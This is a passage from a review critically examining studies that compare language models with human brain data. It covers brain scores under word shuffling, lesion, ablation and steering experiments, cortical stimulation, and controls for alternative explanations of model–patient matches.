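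The participants read only intact sentences, so the experiment perturbs the model's input but not the brain's. It therefore can't show whether the two react alike to shuffling.

One of the sentences was "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen".

| What GPT-2 XL received | Brain score |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 |
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 |
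| Seven such swaps | 0.29 |
| Related words moved far apart | 0.30 |
| The words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Only the content words | 0.28 |
| Only the nouns and pronouns | 0.21 |
| Only the function words ("in every to that") | 0.06 |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Random words | 0.03 |

Reversing the sentence lowered the score by only 24 percent, while removing the content words lowered it by 83 percent. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the match between GPT-2 XL and the brain depends mainly on the meanings of the words, much less on their order or on small grammatical words. The pattern was broadly the same when they also fitted the encoding model to altered sentences.

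To understand "the dog bit the man", a reader has to combine the words in the right way. If a model's brain score stays high when the words are in reverse order, a high score is poor evidence that the model and the brain use the same algorithm to combine words.

Earlier experiments that scanned people while they read shuffled sentences provide a rough human comparison. The language network responded as strongly to shuffled sentences as to intact ones, as long as words that belong together stayed near each other. GPT-2 XL's brain score hardly depended on how close those words were, as the rows for seven swaps and for related words moved apart show. Kauf and colleagues point out this difference. But it may not be a real mismatch, because response strength and prediction accuracy are different measurements.

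A more serious problem is that Kauf and colleagues, like several other groups, assigned sentences at random to fitting or testing, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain responses recorded close together in time resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. To measure how much this matters, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same scans with a model that uses no information about language. It gives similar representations to neighbouring sentences in a passage and unrelated ones to sentences from different passages. With random assignment, this model predicted the scans about as well as GPT-2 XL or better, and it accounted for over 80 percent of the variation that GPT-2 XL explained. When they held out whole passages for testing, its score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score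 fell but stayed above zero.

This suggests another reading of the table. If part of the brain score comes from identifying which passage a sentence belongs to, shuffling the words should lower the score only a little, because "beekeeper's" and "pollen" identify the passage in any order, and removing the content words should lower it a lot. Another sentence from the same passage should score almost as well as the original, and a sentence from a different passage on the same topic should score much worse. The table shows all of this. The same-passage score is somewhat inflated because more than half of the sentences in that condition stayed in place, but the pattern held in a version where only 17 percent did.

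Holding out whole passages still doesn't separate the effects of meaning from those of grammar. Hadidi and colleagues found that a sentence's position in its passage, the word rate, and a fixed set of numbers for each word, regardless of context, together accounted for over 85 percent of what GPT-2 XL explained in these scans. Position and word rate alone accounted for over half of what word meanings explained and over 80 percent of what a measure of syntax explained. They conclude that this dataset isn't suited to separating the two. Kauf and colleagues may still be right that word meanings matter most, but these scans are weak evidence for it.

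### Subtracting single words and next-word prediction

Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, used shuffling for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether any of the match between models and brains remains after subtracting the contributions of single words and next-word prediction. They used scans of eight people who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* at one word every half second. Again, the people saw only intact text.

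Three fairly small versions of GPT-2 each processed the chapter in stretches of 20 words, once in the normal order and once scrambled. Merlin and Toneva also trained a copy of each model further on other parts of the chapter, then compared the original with the tuned copy. The argument is easiest to follow with invented numbers:

1. Scrambling lowers the original model's brain score by 0.02 and the tuned model's by 0.03. The words are the same before and after, so information about single words can't explain either drop.
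2. Scrambling also makes both models worse at predicting the next word. The researchers stop the tuning at a point where it harms both about equally, so lost prediction should account for the same part of each drop.
3. The extra 0.01 must come from something else, such as information carried by several words together.

The third step works only if brain scores rise linearly as next-word prediction improves. In their data the two had a correlation of 0.61, so a straight line is a rough approximation. When Hadidi and colleagues held out continuous stretches of text in three datasets, the relationship disappeared among models that take context into account. It often appears in other datasets.

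Merlin and Toneva found a leftover effect in two areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, in all three models. But the stronger of the two results had a p-value of 0.027, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for testing several regions. If none of the eight language regions they list had a real effect and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value of 0.027 or lower about a fifth of the time. Agreement among the three models adds little evidence, because they belong to the same family and the scans come from the same eight readers. The effect also got smaller as the models got bigger.

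A simpler comparison in the same experiment may be more informative. The tuned model predicted the next word in scrambled text better than the original model did in normal text, yet its brain score was lower. So a model can get better at prediction while its match with the brain gets worse.

The two shuffling studies got broadly similar results but appear to disagree about structure beyond single words. In both, shuffling lowered the brain scores, but the shuffled text still predicted brain activity fairly well. Kauf and colleagues say structure isn't critical to the match, while Merlin and Toneva think it probably contributes. A loss of up to 24 percent is easily compatible with some contribution from structure. The two papers also mean slightly different things by structure. Kauf and colleagues were testing syntax, whereas Merlin and Toneva were studying information carried by several words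 together, which could include what is happening in the story. Neither study settles the question, because one used confounded scans and the other found an effect that doesn't survive correction.

### Swapping who did what to whom

Kauf and colleagues suggested testing sentences in which only the word order shows who did what. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) did this in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*. They gave the same 108 sentences to 30 people and to language models, which allows a direct comparison. One set of sentences began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some versions added words or replaced one, and others swapped the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

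For every pair of sentences, Fodor and colleagues measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar the model's internal representations were, then correlated the two sets of similarities. Over all 5,778 pairs, most kinds of model did about equally well, because most pairs have few words in common and are easy to tell apart. The 918 pairs from the same family were the informative ones. For those pairs, the table gives the average correlations with activity in the language network and with similarity ratings from 502 other people.

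| Representation of the sentence | Brain activity | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word meanings for each role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The negative figures mean that a model represented two sentences as similar because they shared words, while the brain's responses to them differed. The transformers did better than a plain average of word meanings but worse than representations that explicitly mark who did what to whom. This is evidence against the idea that transformers and brains build the same representation of a sentence.

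All the correlations with brain activity are small, and the one for people's own ratings of sentence similarity is close to zero. If the scans don't reflect how similar people think two sentences are, a model's poor match with the scans is weak evidence about the model.

The other reason is that the result depends on how the researchers read out a model's representation. They reduced each sentence to a single list of numbers. When they instead asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, better than any other method. The representation that best matched the brain also used GPT-4 to label the role of each word. Language models can work out these roles, as Fodor and colleagues acknowledge, even if a summary of their internal activity gives the roles too little weight.

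Their transformers included Llama 3, which is newer than GPT-2 but well behind the strongest models of 2026. Size may matter for this kind of experiment. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) changed the structure of text in ways that no human language would, then measured how much worse GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models of different sizes predicted it. Larger models relied less on structure and more on meaning, and the changes impaired their predictions less. The GPT-2 results on shuffled words may therefore not hold for larger models. The experiments had no human participants, but if people's difficulty with the altered text stays the same, the models' responses will become less humanlike as the models grow.

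### Sentences on which models disagree

Most sentences are useless for telling rival models apart, because nearly every model handles them the same way. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* with nine models, ranging from a table of how often one word follows another to five transformers, including GPT-2. The researchers showed 100 people pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which they would be more likely to come across. For pairs drawn at random from Reddit comments, the nine models predicted people's choices about equally well. Even the table of word pairs did well, though nobody thinks people understand English by looking up word pairs.

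So Golan and colleagues searched for sentence pairs that two models ranked in opposite order. GPT-2, for example, gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another transformer, ELECTRA, did the reverse, and all ten people who saw the pair made the same choice as ELECTRA. Two opposite rankings can't both match people's, so every such pair is evidence against at least one of the models. The models now differed widely in how well they matched people. GPT-2 and a transformer called RoBERTa did best, and the table of word pairs did worst.

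They also made up sentences by replacing words one at a time, so that one model's probability fell while another's did not. These sentences separated the models further, and the three weakest scored well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Even the best models failed on some of them. GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", and all ten people disagreed. For every model, people usually chose a natural sentence over an altered version to which the model gave at least as high a probability.

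A match on random sentences is weak evidence that a model and the brain run the same algorithm, because rival models predict that match too. The evidence is stronger when the match is on sentences for which the models make different predictions. Evelina Fedorenko and Eghbal Hosseini applied the same idea to brain recordings, using sentences that different models represented differently.

Researchers can use this design only to choose between the candidates they include. The nine models differed in their training text as well as their architecture, so a failure doesn't show which was responsible. The design also compares only judgements, so a model could agree with people on every pair and still reach its answers by different steps.

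Researchers could use the same approach to test algorithms directly by writing down two procedures and looking for sentences on which they differ. One procedure might assign roles by word order and the other by plausibility. They agree on nearly everything people say, but not on "The mother gave the candle the daughter", an example that Kauf and colleagues mention. The candle receives the daughter according to word order, but people typically assume that the daughter received the candle. Researchers could make the literal reading gradually less absurd and record when people and a model switch to it. If people and the model switched at different points, they would be weighing word order against plausibility differently, even if they agreed on every ordinary sentence.

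## Changing a model's internals and comparing with brain recordings or stimulation

Changing intermediate states can distinguish systems that respond alike to every input, and researchers can make such changes freely in a language model. They can then compare the altered model with brain recordings from people who are reading or listening, as most studies do, or with reports of what happens when surgeons pass a current through the cortex.

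### Lesioning a model and measuring its brain score again

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) damaged six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They used existing scans of 112 people who had listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their native language (49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French). For each model, they fitted an encoding model to the last layer's activity and measured the brain score.

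To choose which weights to damage, Cui and colleagues trained each model further on novels in each of the three languages separately. They scored each weight's importance for a language from its size and its gradients, much as in the OLMoE lesions. They then added up each weight's three scores and zeroed the top 1 percent of weights in every layer and component, which they call the shared core. As a control, they removed weights at random.

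Lesioning the core lowered the brain score, averaged over the whole brain, by 60 percent, but it also destroyed the model's command of language. In one of the Qwen models, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A perplexity of 6.75 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between about seven equally likely tokens. Giving equal probability to every token in this model's vocabulary would result in a perplexity of about 150,000, the size of the vocabulary. The damaged model's perplexity was about 25 times higher than that, presumably because it gave high probability to the wrong tokens.

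Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the brain score may have fallen because the lesions disrupted the whole model. Their random lesions don't rule this out, because removing the same number of weights doesn't necessarily do the same amount of harm. They suggest varying the size of the lesion and comparing lesions that impair next-word prediction equally. If the score fell further after a core lesion than after a larger random lesion that raised perplexity just as much, the core weights would have some special connection with the score. Without that comparison, we mainly learn that a model predicts the brain's response to language less well when it can no longer process language.

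The 40 percent of the score that remained is arguably more surprising. If the other models were as badly damaged as the Qwen one, something unrelated to following the story still predicted people's brain activity. Timing is one possible explanation. The researchers averaged the model's activity over the words spoken during each two-second scan, so even meaningless activity could reflect when the narrator paused.

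In a second set of lesions, Cui and colleagues removed weights that mattered much more for one language than for the other two. The models still largely worked, and the effects on the brain score were smaller. The score fell most for participants who spoke the targeted language. English lesions also affected French speakers more than Chinese speakers, and French lesions affected English speakers more than Chinese speakers. Cui and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the brain processes all languages with a shared system that has some specialisations for each.

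This doesn't follow, because every participant heard the story in their own language and the model received the text in the same language. Removing the weights that matter for French makes a model worse at processing French, so it will also be worse at predicting the scans of anyone listening to French, even if the brains of French, English and Chinese speakers all work the same way.

The lesions show which weights the encoding model depends on. The study did not perturb the participants' brains, so there is no effect in people to compare with the effects of the lesions. Cui and colleagues say that the results do not imply that the cortex implements the same algorithm as a transformer.

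### Training a model to stop predicting the brain

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to lower the brain score without badly damaging the model. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion weights, with the *Harry Potter* scans from their earlier study and scans of six people reading stories from a radio show.

They gave each model a second output that learned to predict the scans from the model's internal activity. At the same time, they trained the rest of the model to make that activity less useful for predicting the scans, and continued its ordinary training on the text. The control models had the same training, except that the scans were shuffled so that they no longer matched the text.

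Merlin and Toneva then compared the two kinds of model on more than 200 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier on the model's activity to predict a linguistic property, such as whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is grammatical. They included only pairs of models that differed significantly in brain score but not in how well they predicted text. With BERT and the *Harry Potter* scans, for example, this left six of the eight participants.

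The controls won significantly more often overall. They were also ahead in syntax, semantics, morphology, reasoning and discourse, but none of these five differences was significant when averaged over all the models and sets of scans. The overall result held for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on one set of scans (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the other, where the training had removed less. These results are counts of wins, so they don't measure how much better the controls did.

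Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that brain activity varies with many properties of the text, including word meaning and word class, so a model that loses whatever predicts the scans also loses information about these properties, which is what the classifiers test for. Suppose we trained a model to be useless for predicting how long readers look at each word. It would probably get worse at telling nouns from function words, since readers often skip short function words, but we wouldn't conclude that grammar depends on eye movements.

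Shuffled scans can't rule this out, because they contain no information about the text that the model could lose. A more informative control would remove another real signal, such as reading times, that is about as closely related to the text as the scans are. If removing the brain signal still did more harm, the extra harm would come from something specific to that signal.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the scans better. These models did better than the controls in every combination of model and scans. They also did better than the original models, which had no extra training, in most combinations, but worse in some.

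### What a brain score measures

Both studies treat the brain score as a sign that the model processes language somewhat like the brain does. Yang, He and colleagues (2026; a different Yang from the one who compared LLaVA with stroke patients) tested that assumption in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, using the same *Little Prince* scans as Cui and colleagues. They divided each brain into 416 regions and predicted each region's activity from each of the 12 layers of a multilingual version of BERT.

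The predictions were better than chance across much of the brain in all three languages, but weak. Averaged over large networks of regions, the correlation between predicted and real activity never exceeded 0.038, which corresponds to about 0.1 percent of the variation. Nobody would expect a correlation near 1, because the scans are noisy and many of the regions have little to do with language. Still, a lesion that lowers a whole-brain score by 60 percent may be lowering a score that was already very small.

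Yang and colleagues found no progression in which early layers predicted the areas that process speech first and late layers predicted the areas that come later. We might expect such a progression if the scores reflected shared steps of processing. Most pairs of layers predicted most regions about equally well, even though the model's internal activity changed steadily from layer to layer. GPT-2 gave similar results, and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model showed larger differences between layers but no progression either. The scores across layers also did not follow the model's success at predicting words.

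FastText gives each word a fixed list of 300 numbers whatever the sentence, yet it predicted the scans slightly better in all three languages than BERT, a transformer that takes context into account. Context did contribute something, because BERT's last layer explained variation in 46 regions that its input layer couldn't, and the reverse was true in none. Context might have contributed more if the story had been more complicated or if BERT had received more than one sentence at a time. But the scores mostly seem to reflect information about individual words, which very different systems can share.

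If fixed word vectors predict these scans about as well as a transformer does, a lesion could lower the prediction score just by making words harder to tell apart. The drop would then not be evidence about how the model or the brain combines words.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes a battery of four tests called L-PACT for deciding when a brain score supports a stronger claim:

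1. Does the model's activity predict brain activity better than simple features of the text, and better than fake features such as random numbers, the model's activity shifted in time, or its activity for shuffled words?
2. Does the model match some recording sites better than others in the same pattern as one part of the brain matches the rest?
3. If one kind of information is removed from the model's activity, such as how surprising each word is, does prediction suffer most for the corresponding brain response?
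4. Is the score reasonably high compared with how well brain recordings agree with each other?

Jia applied the tests to six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion weights, and to three sets of recordings from electrodes inside the skull or magnetic sensors outside it. None of the 146 final cases passed any of the four tests. Many intermediate results would have counted as successes under looser criteria.

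| Test | Comparisons | Favourable without the strict controls | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 414 | 196 | 0 |
| Pattern across sites | 2,304 | 1,224 | 0 |
| Removing one kind of information | 4,320 | 2,710 | 0 |

In the middle column, for example, 1,224 of 2,304 similarities are positive, only slightly more than half. A researcher who counted every positive similarity as a success would therefore report over a thousand successes, even if they were mostly noise.

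But L-PACT had hardly any good brain scores to start with, so it doesn't show that good scores disappear under proper controls. The correlation between predicted and real brain activity was above zero in only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the first test. The 196 favourable cases only did better than the simple features, which often did even worse. Other researchers have used GPT-2 to predict activity in one of these sets of recordings well above chance, so the problem may be how this analysis prepared the data. All 4,320 comparisons in the third test failed, and the recorded reason each time was that no model had passed the first test, so the third test added no independent evidence.

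It is also unclear whether a human brain would pass the four tests. Jia planted an artificial signal in the data to check that the tests can give a positive result, and it passed all four. Jia also substituted real brain recordings for the model. They passed the second and fourth tests in one set of recordings and failed them in another, and Jia didn't run the first and third tests on them. A model that fails the tests may therefore still have something in common with the brain. Jia concludes only that prediction scores alone are not enough to establish alignment and that larger models might do better.

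### Units chosen with a test from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find a person's language network with a localizer. They scan the person reading sentences and lists of made-up words, and pick out the areas that respond more to the sentences. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews evidence that this network is selective for language and causally important for it.

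AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models the same test, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They ranked every unit in the running state by how reliably it was more active for the sentences. An 8-billion-weight Llama model has 131,072 of these units, counting each layer separately, so the top 1 percent is about 1,310.

Setting those units to zero impaired the models' language much more than removing random units did. Intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and most still did after losing a random 1 percent of their units. Without its language units, a Mistral model wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Across ten models, removing only the top 0.125 percent lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

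The language units also behaved somewhat like the brain's language network. They were most active for sentences, less active for scrambled words or for sentences with nonsense words in place of the content words, and least active for scrambled nonsense. The way AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the units explains why activity was higher for sentences than for scrambled nonsense, but not why the other two conditions fell in between. The units were also less active for arithmetic and computer code than for sentences, and a small set of them predicted brain activity better than the same number of randomly chosen units.

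Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle argue in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) that the lesion results may have little to do with language. A model's units are seldom at zero, so setting them to zero can put the model in a state it never normally reaches. Suppose a unit always has a value between 38 and 42, depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. Replacing its value with 40 removes that information and changes little else. Replacing it with 0 also removes the information, but it moves the unit by about ten times the width of its normal range, which alone may cause errors in later layers.

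Hanna and colleagues think the localizer makes this worse. Language models have a few outlier units with values up to 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer, and rounding these values can ruin a model. They argue that a search for large differences in activity will tend to pick out these units, so AlKhamissi and colleagues may have found and removed outliers rather than a language network.

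Their point about zero is sound, but their point about selection is weaker than it looks. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units with a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by a measure of how much the values vary. Multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 increases both the difference and the variation 20-fold, so the result stays the same. An outlier therefore ranks highly only if it responds consistently to sentences. Some outliers may do this, and removing them could still cause harm unrelated to language.

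Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) come close to a reply in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, although they don't present it as one. For each of 67 rules of English, they used a similar localizer to find the units that respond most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they split the sentences for a rule in half and ran the localizer on each half, the two sets of units overlapped by 63 to 95 percent. When they instead used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them ungrammatical, the overlap was about 1 percent. If the localizer simply picked out outliers, it should have found the same units whatever the labels.

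Setting the selected 1 percent of units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced the units' values with the average instead of zero, accuracy again fell more for the selected units than for random ones. But the effect varied widely between models. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in a Gemma model, 12.7 in a Mistral one, and an average of only 3.9 in the other five, including 0.8 in DeepSeek.

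The most thorough answer comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The researchers used interchange interventions, swapping values between slightly different inputs so that no unit took an abnormal value. For each task, they estimated which 0.1 percent of the feed-forward units mattered most, then swapped those units' values while the model did the other tasks.

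| Units that matter for | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Setting the units to zero gave similar results to setting them to their average, so zero-ablation isn't always as misleading as Hanna and colleagues feared. AlKhamissi and colleagues may still have removed some outliers, since they chose their units differently.

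This comes closer to a matching perturbation effect than anything involving brain scores, because it can be compared with an effect in people. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic and reason about what others are thinking. Similarly, after losing their language units, the models made grammatical errors but could mostly still reason. Han and colleagues conclude that the models developed the same division between language and reasoning as the brain.

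This evidence for a shared algorithm has two problems. First, Han and colleagues also tested GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, and its units still divided into one group for the language tasks and another for everything else. Some of that division may therefore come from differences between the tasks' texts rather than from separate machinery for reasoning. Second, even a real division, like the one between faces and objects in Dobs's vision network, would show only that the model and the brain divide up the work in the same way, not that they run the same algorithm.

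The models' language units may not form a single system. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that are enough for a model to do a task, in five linguistic tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five tasks that need knowledge or reasoning. On a scale from 0 (no shared connections) to 1 (identical circuits), the median overlap between two linguistic circuits was 0.15, hardly more than the 0.11 between a linguistic circuit and one of the others. The human language network, by contrast, responds to both grammar and word meaning. Linguistic circuits did perform better on each other's tasks than on the reasoning tasks, a clearer division than the overlap showed.

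### Electrical stimulation and steering

Stimulation is the most direct way to perturb language in a living brain. Before removing a tumour near the language network, surgeons often wake the patient and ask them to name drawings while a probe passes a few milliamps through a small patch of cortex for a few seconds. At most sites this has no effect, but at some the patient stops speaking, and at others they can say "this is a" but can't find the name, or they say the wrong one.

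In 1989, George Ojemann and colleagues reported maps of 117 patients. They found that the sites essential for naming were often only one or two square centimetres and that their position varied a lot from person to person. Hugues Duffau and colleagues have also stimulated fibre bundles beneath the cortex. Stimulating a ventral bundle tended to cause semantic errors, while stimulating a dorsal one tended to cause errors of sound, which fits the two streams that many neuroscientists propose.

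Electrical stimulation data are in some ways better than stroke data for comparison with a model. The effect begins and ends with the current, so the patient has no time to adapt, and the same patient can name the same drawing with and without it. If someone says "goat" for a sheep only while the current is on, we can be fairly sure that the current caused the error. But surgeons test only the places they need to, a tumour or epilepsy may already have reorganised the patient's brain, and the current can affect distant areas connected to the stimulated site.

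Steering is also temporary, but it usually has a quite different effect. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered 17 models towards concepts such as Paris. They built the steering direction for Paris by comparing sentences about the city with neutral ones, much as in the experiments on aphasic speech. Steering made words like "Eiffel" more probable relative to words about Tokyo, and a neutral story would drift towards the Eiffel Tower while remaining fluent.

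Steering adds content, such as Paris, that researchers have extracted from the model beforehand, but stimulating language cortex doesn't add chosen content to a person's speech. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield found that current in the motor cortex could make a silent patient cry out, but that it didn't make patients speak words. When current affected language, it interrupted it. Adding noise to a group of units while the model names a single drawing, and then removing the noise, would be a closer counterpart to stimulation.

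Doses would also be hard to compare between language models and brains, because researchers can't yet compare them even between language models. In a standard analysis by Wu and colleagues, steering seemed to work better in larger models. But the researchers had added the direction at the same nominal strength in every model, which amounted to 12 to 27 percent of the size of the running state, depending on the model. They then set the strength as a fraction of that size, and chose the layer and strength for each model using a separate set of concepts. Steering still worked in models of every size, but the trend was no longer significant, though they couldn't rule out a moderate one.

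The effect of steering also rose with strength up to a point, then fell as the model's output broke down. An experimenter who tested only one strength could therefore see a large effect, a small one or gibberish, and could match a patient's response by choosing the right strength. Surgeons face a similar limit when they stimulate the brain, because too strong a current can set off a seizure.

The same audit found problems with lesions. Wu and colleagues removed the units that mattered most for Chinese or for English, and checked whether each lesion harmed its own language more than the other. The Chinese lesions did so in all 17 models, but the English ones did so reliably in only 5. When they ranked units by how active they were instead of by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, each kind of lesion was selective in 7 of the 9 models they tested. So whether a model seems to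 have separate units for English depends partly on how researchers rank the units. Cui and colleagues used only one way of ranking to find their language-specific weights, so their result may also depend on that choice.

There seems to be no published experiment that stimulates people's language cortex, applies a corresponding perturbation inside a language model and compares the effects on the same task. The stroke studies come closest. One obstacle is that electric current affects neurons that lie next to each other, whereas the units of an ordinary language model are numbered arbitrarily and have no positions, so there is no patch of neighbouring units to disturb.

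### A precedent in monkey vision

Vision researchers have found a way round this obstacle. In *Do Topographic Deep ANN Models of the Primate Ventral Stream Predict the Perceptual Effects of Direct IT Cortical Interventions?* (2024), Martin Schrimpf and colleagues used networks whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. They trained the networks to categorise images and to give nearby units similar responses. Units that respond to faces therefore end up close together, as such neurons do in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys.

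Schrimpf and colleagues then specified how electrical stimulation, suppressing neurons with light and suppressing them with a drug should each change the activity of units near a given point. They compared the networks' behaviour with nine results from earlier experiments on monkeys. In work of this kind, Arash Afraz and colleagues had found that stimulating face-selective sites made monkeys more likely to report a face in a noisy image.

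The networks correctly predicted the direction of all nine results without being fitted to them. They predicted the size of the effects less accurately, overestimating some and underestimating others. They also couldn't reproduce differences between the left and right hemispheres, because they had only one sheet. For comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues tested networks whose units had random positions, or positions assigned only after training. These predicted fewer than half of the results.

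This avoids several weaknesses of the language studies. The researchers perturbed both systems, decided in advance which change in the network corresponded to which intervention in the monkey, and included control networks that could have done just as well. But the controls also show that the match depends on how the units are arranged on the sheet. Rearranging them changes which units a simulated current affects together, but not how the network categorises an image. Two networks that carry out the same steps can therefore respond differently to stimulation. A match is thus evidence mainly about where functions lie, and a mismatch needn't mean that the algorithms differ.

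A similar experiment on language may now be possible, because researchers have begun to train language models whose units have positions. A localizer could pick out the language areas in both the patient and the model. Before the operation, the researchers would use the model to predict which sites would produce semantic errors, sound errors or silence when stimulated, and for which drawings. They would also make predictions with a model whose units had been shuffled after training. Comparing both sets of predictions with the surgeon's map could then show whether the layout mattered. To test the steps of naming as well, the researchers would need a second control model with a similar layout but a different way of getting from the drawing to the word.

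## Alternative explanations and the controls that separate them

A damaged language model can match a patient for at least seven reasons other than a shared algorithm. Several may apply at once, but researchers can test them separately because each predicts something that a shared algorithm doesn't.

### Few ways to go wrong

Some tests have so few possible results that very different systems will agree. The sentence-completion test that Fridriksson and colleagues gave to LLaVA has ten items, and each answer falls into one of seven types, so there are only 8,008 possible sets of counts. The researchers tried 7,200 settings of layer and noise, and found 88 patients whose counts exactly matched those of a damaged copy of the model. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a patient who gets every item right matches any copy that also does.

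The picture-naming test has 175 drawings, so results can differ more, but some types of error are rare in everyone. Patients in the sample that Yang and colleagues used made fewer than two mixed errors on average, so a system that made none would come close to most patients' counts for that type.

If the test explains the match, much simpler systems should match patients just as well. An n-gram model, for example, predicts the next word from how often it has followed the previous few words in a body of text. It could complete "The grass is", and researchers could damage it by adding noise to its counts. For naming, they could add noise to a table of how strongly each drawing is associated with each word. They could also generate error profiles at random from the range that patients produce. If the language model and the brain share an algorithm, the language model should match patients clearly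 better than all of these, especially in predicting which drawings patients get wrong.

### Damage of any kind

Severe damage makes almost any system give fewer correct answers and more silence or nonsense. Yang and colleagues found that LLaVA's correct answers fell steadily from 96.5 percent at the lowest dose of noise to 0.6 percent at the highest. In their patients, correct answers and failures to respond together made up 69 percent of the average profile. A model damaged to the right overall severity could therefore reproduce much of a patient's profile, regardless of where in the model the damage was.

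If this explanation is right, a lesion's location shouldn't matter once severity is equal. Random lesions of the same size aren't enough to test this, because lesions of equal size can do unequal harm. Roll and colleagues therefore controlled for both size and severity. In a small Gemma model, targeted lesions made the answers shorter and less varied, and zeroing the same number of weights at random didn't have the same effect. They then paired lesions of feed-forward blocks with lesions of attention that had changed the next-token probabilities by almost the same amount. Across 96 pairs in two models, the median distance between the paired symptom profiles, with all symptoms combined, was still 28 percentage points.

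That is weaker evidence that location matters than it appears, because repeating a lesion with a different random choice of weights also changes the symptoms. In a smaller check on one model, repeats of the same lesion differed by an average of 13.5 points, while lesions of different parts differed by an average of 17.3. Much of the difference between any two lesions of different parts may therefore be due to chance.

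Severity matching would also help to interpret the lesions that *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* selected for making a model's output resemble Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. On multiple-choice questions about general facts and world history, the lesions that reached their target typically cut the probability of the right answer to about two fifths of its former value. A language deficit could explain some of this drop, since the questions are in language, but so could general damage. Comparing the selected lesions with random ones that do equal harm on these questions would show whether the selected ones did anything more specific to language.

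### A wide search

A search over thousands of lesions will find a good match for many patients even if the lesions have nothing in common with strokes. Such a chance match should fail on anything the search didn't use. If the lesion and the stroke disrupted the same step, the match should carry over to other tasks that need that step.

The South Carolina researchers already have the data for such a test, because their patients took both the naming test and the sentence-completion test. For each patient, they could choose the damaged copy of LLaVA that best fits the naming errors and then give that copy the sentence-completion test. It should predict the patient's completions better than copies fitted to other patients with equally severe aphasia do. They could also use half the patients to choose a rule for assigning lesions and test the rule on the other half.

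Roll and colleagues ran a related test on models alone. They trained a classifier to tell from a symptom profile whether a lesion was in attention or in a feed-forward block, then tested it on a model it hadn't seen. It was right 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The average profiles of the two kinds of lesion differ, but a single profile barely indicates where the damage is. This result is discouraging for attempts to infer the right layer from one patient's errors.

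### Scoring that hides differences

Two systems can fail in different ways and still get the same label, and the choice of scoring program can make them look more alike. Yang and colleagues compared an older rule-based program with the neural one they eventually used. The percentages below are for the same kind of model output.

| Response | Older program | Neural program | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
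| Unrelated error | 24.1 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| No response | 0 | 11.8 | 15.3 |

Changing the scorer made the same model look more like the patients. One criterion for comparing scorers was how closely the model's scored error proportions matched the patients', which could favour a scorer that exaggerates the resemblance. This probably did little harm here, because the neural scorer also agreed best with human experts, on 89 percent of responses.

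Automated scorers can also miss failures that no person would produce. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, experts labelled 77 answers from the steered models as machine failures. A language model judge gave only 23 of them the same label, and the researchers' own classifier gave it to 51.

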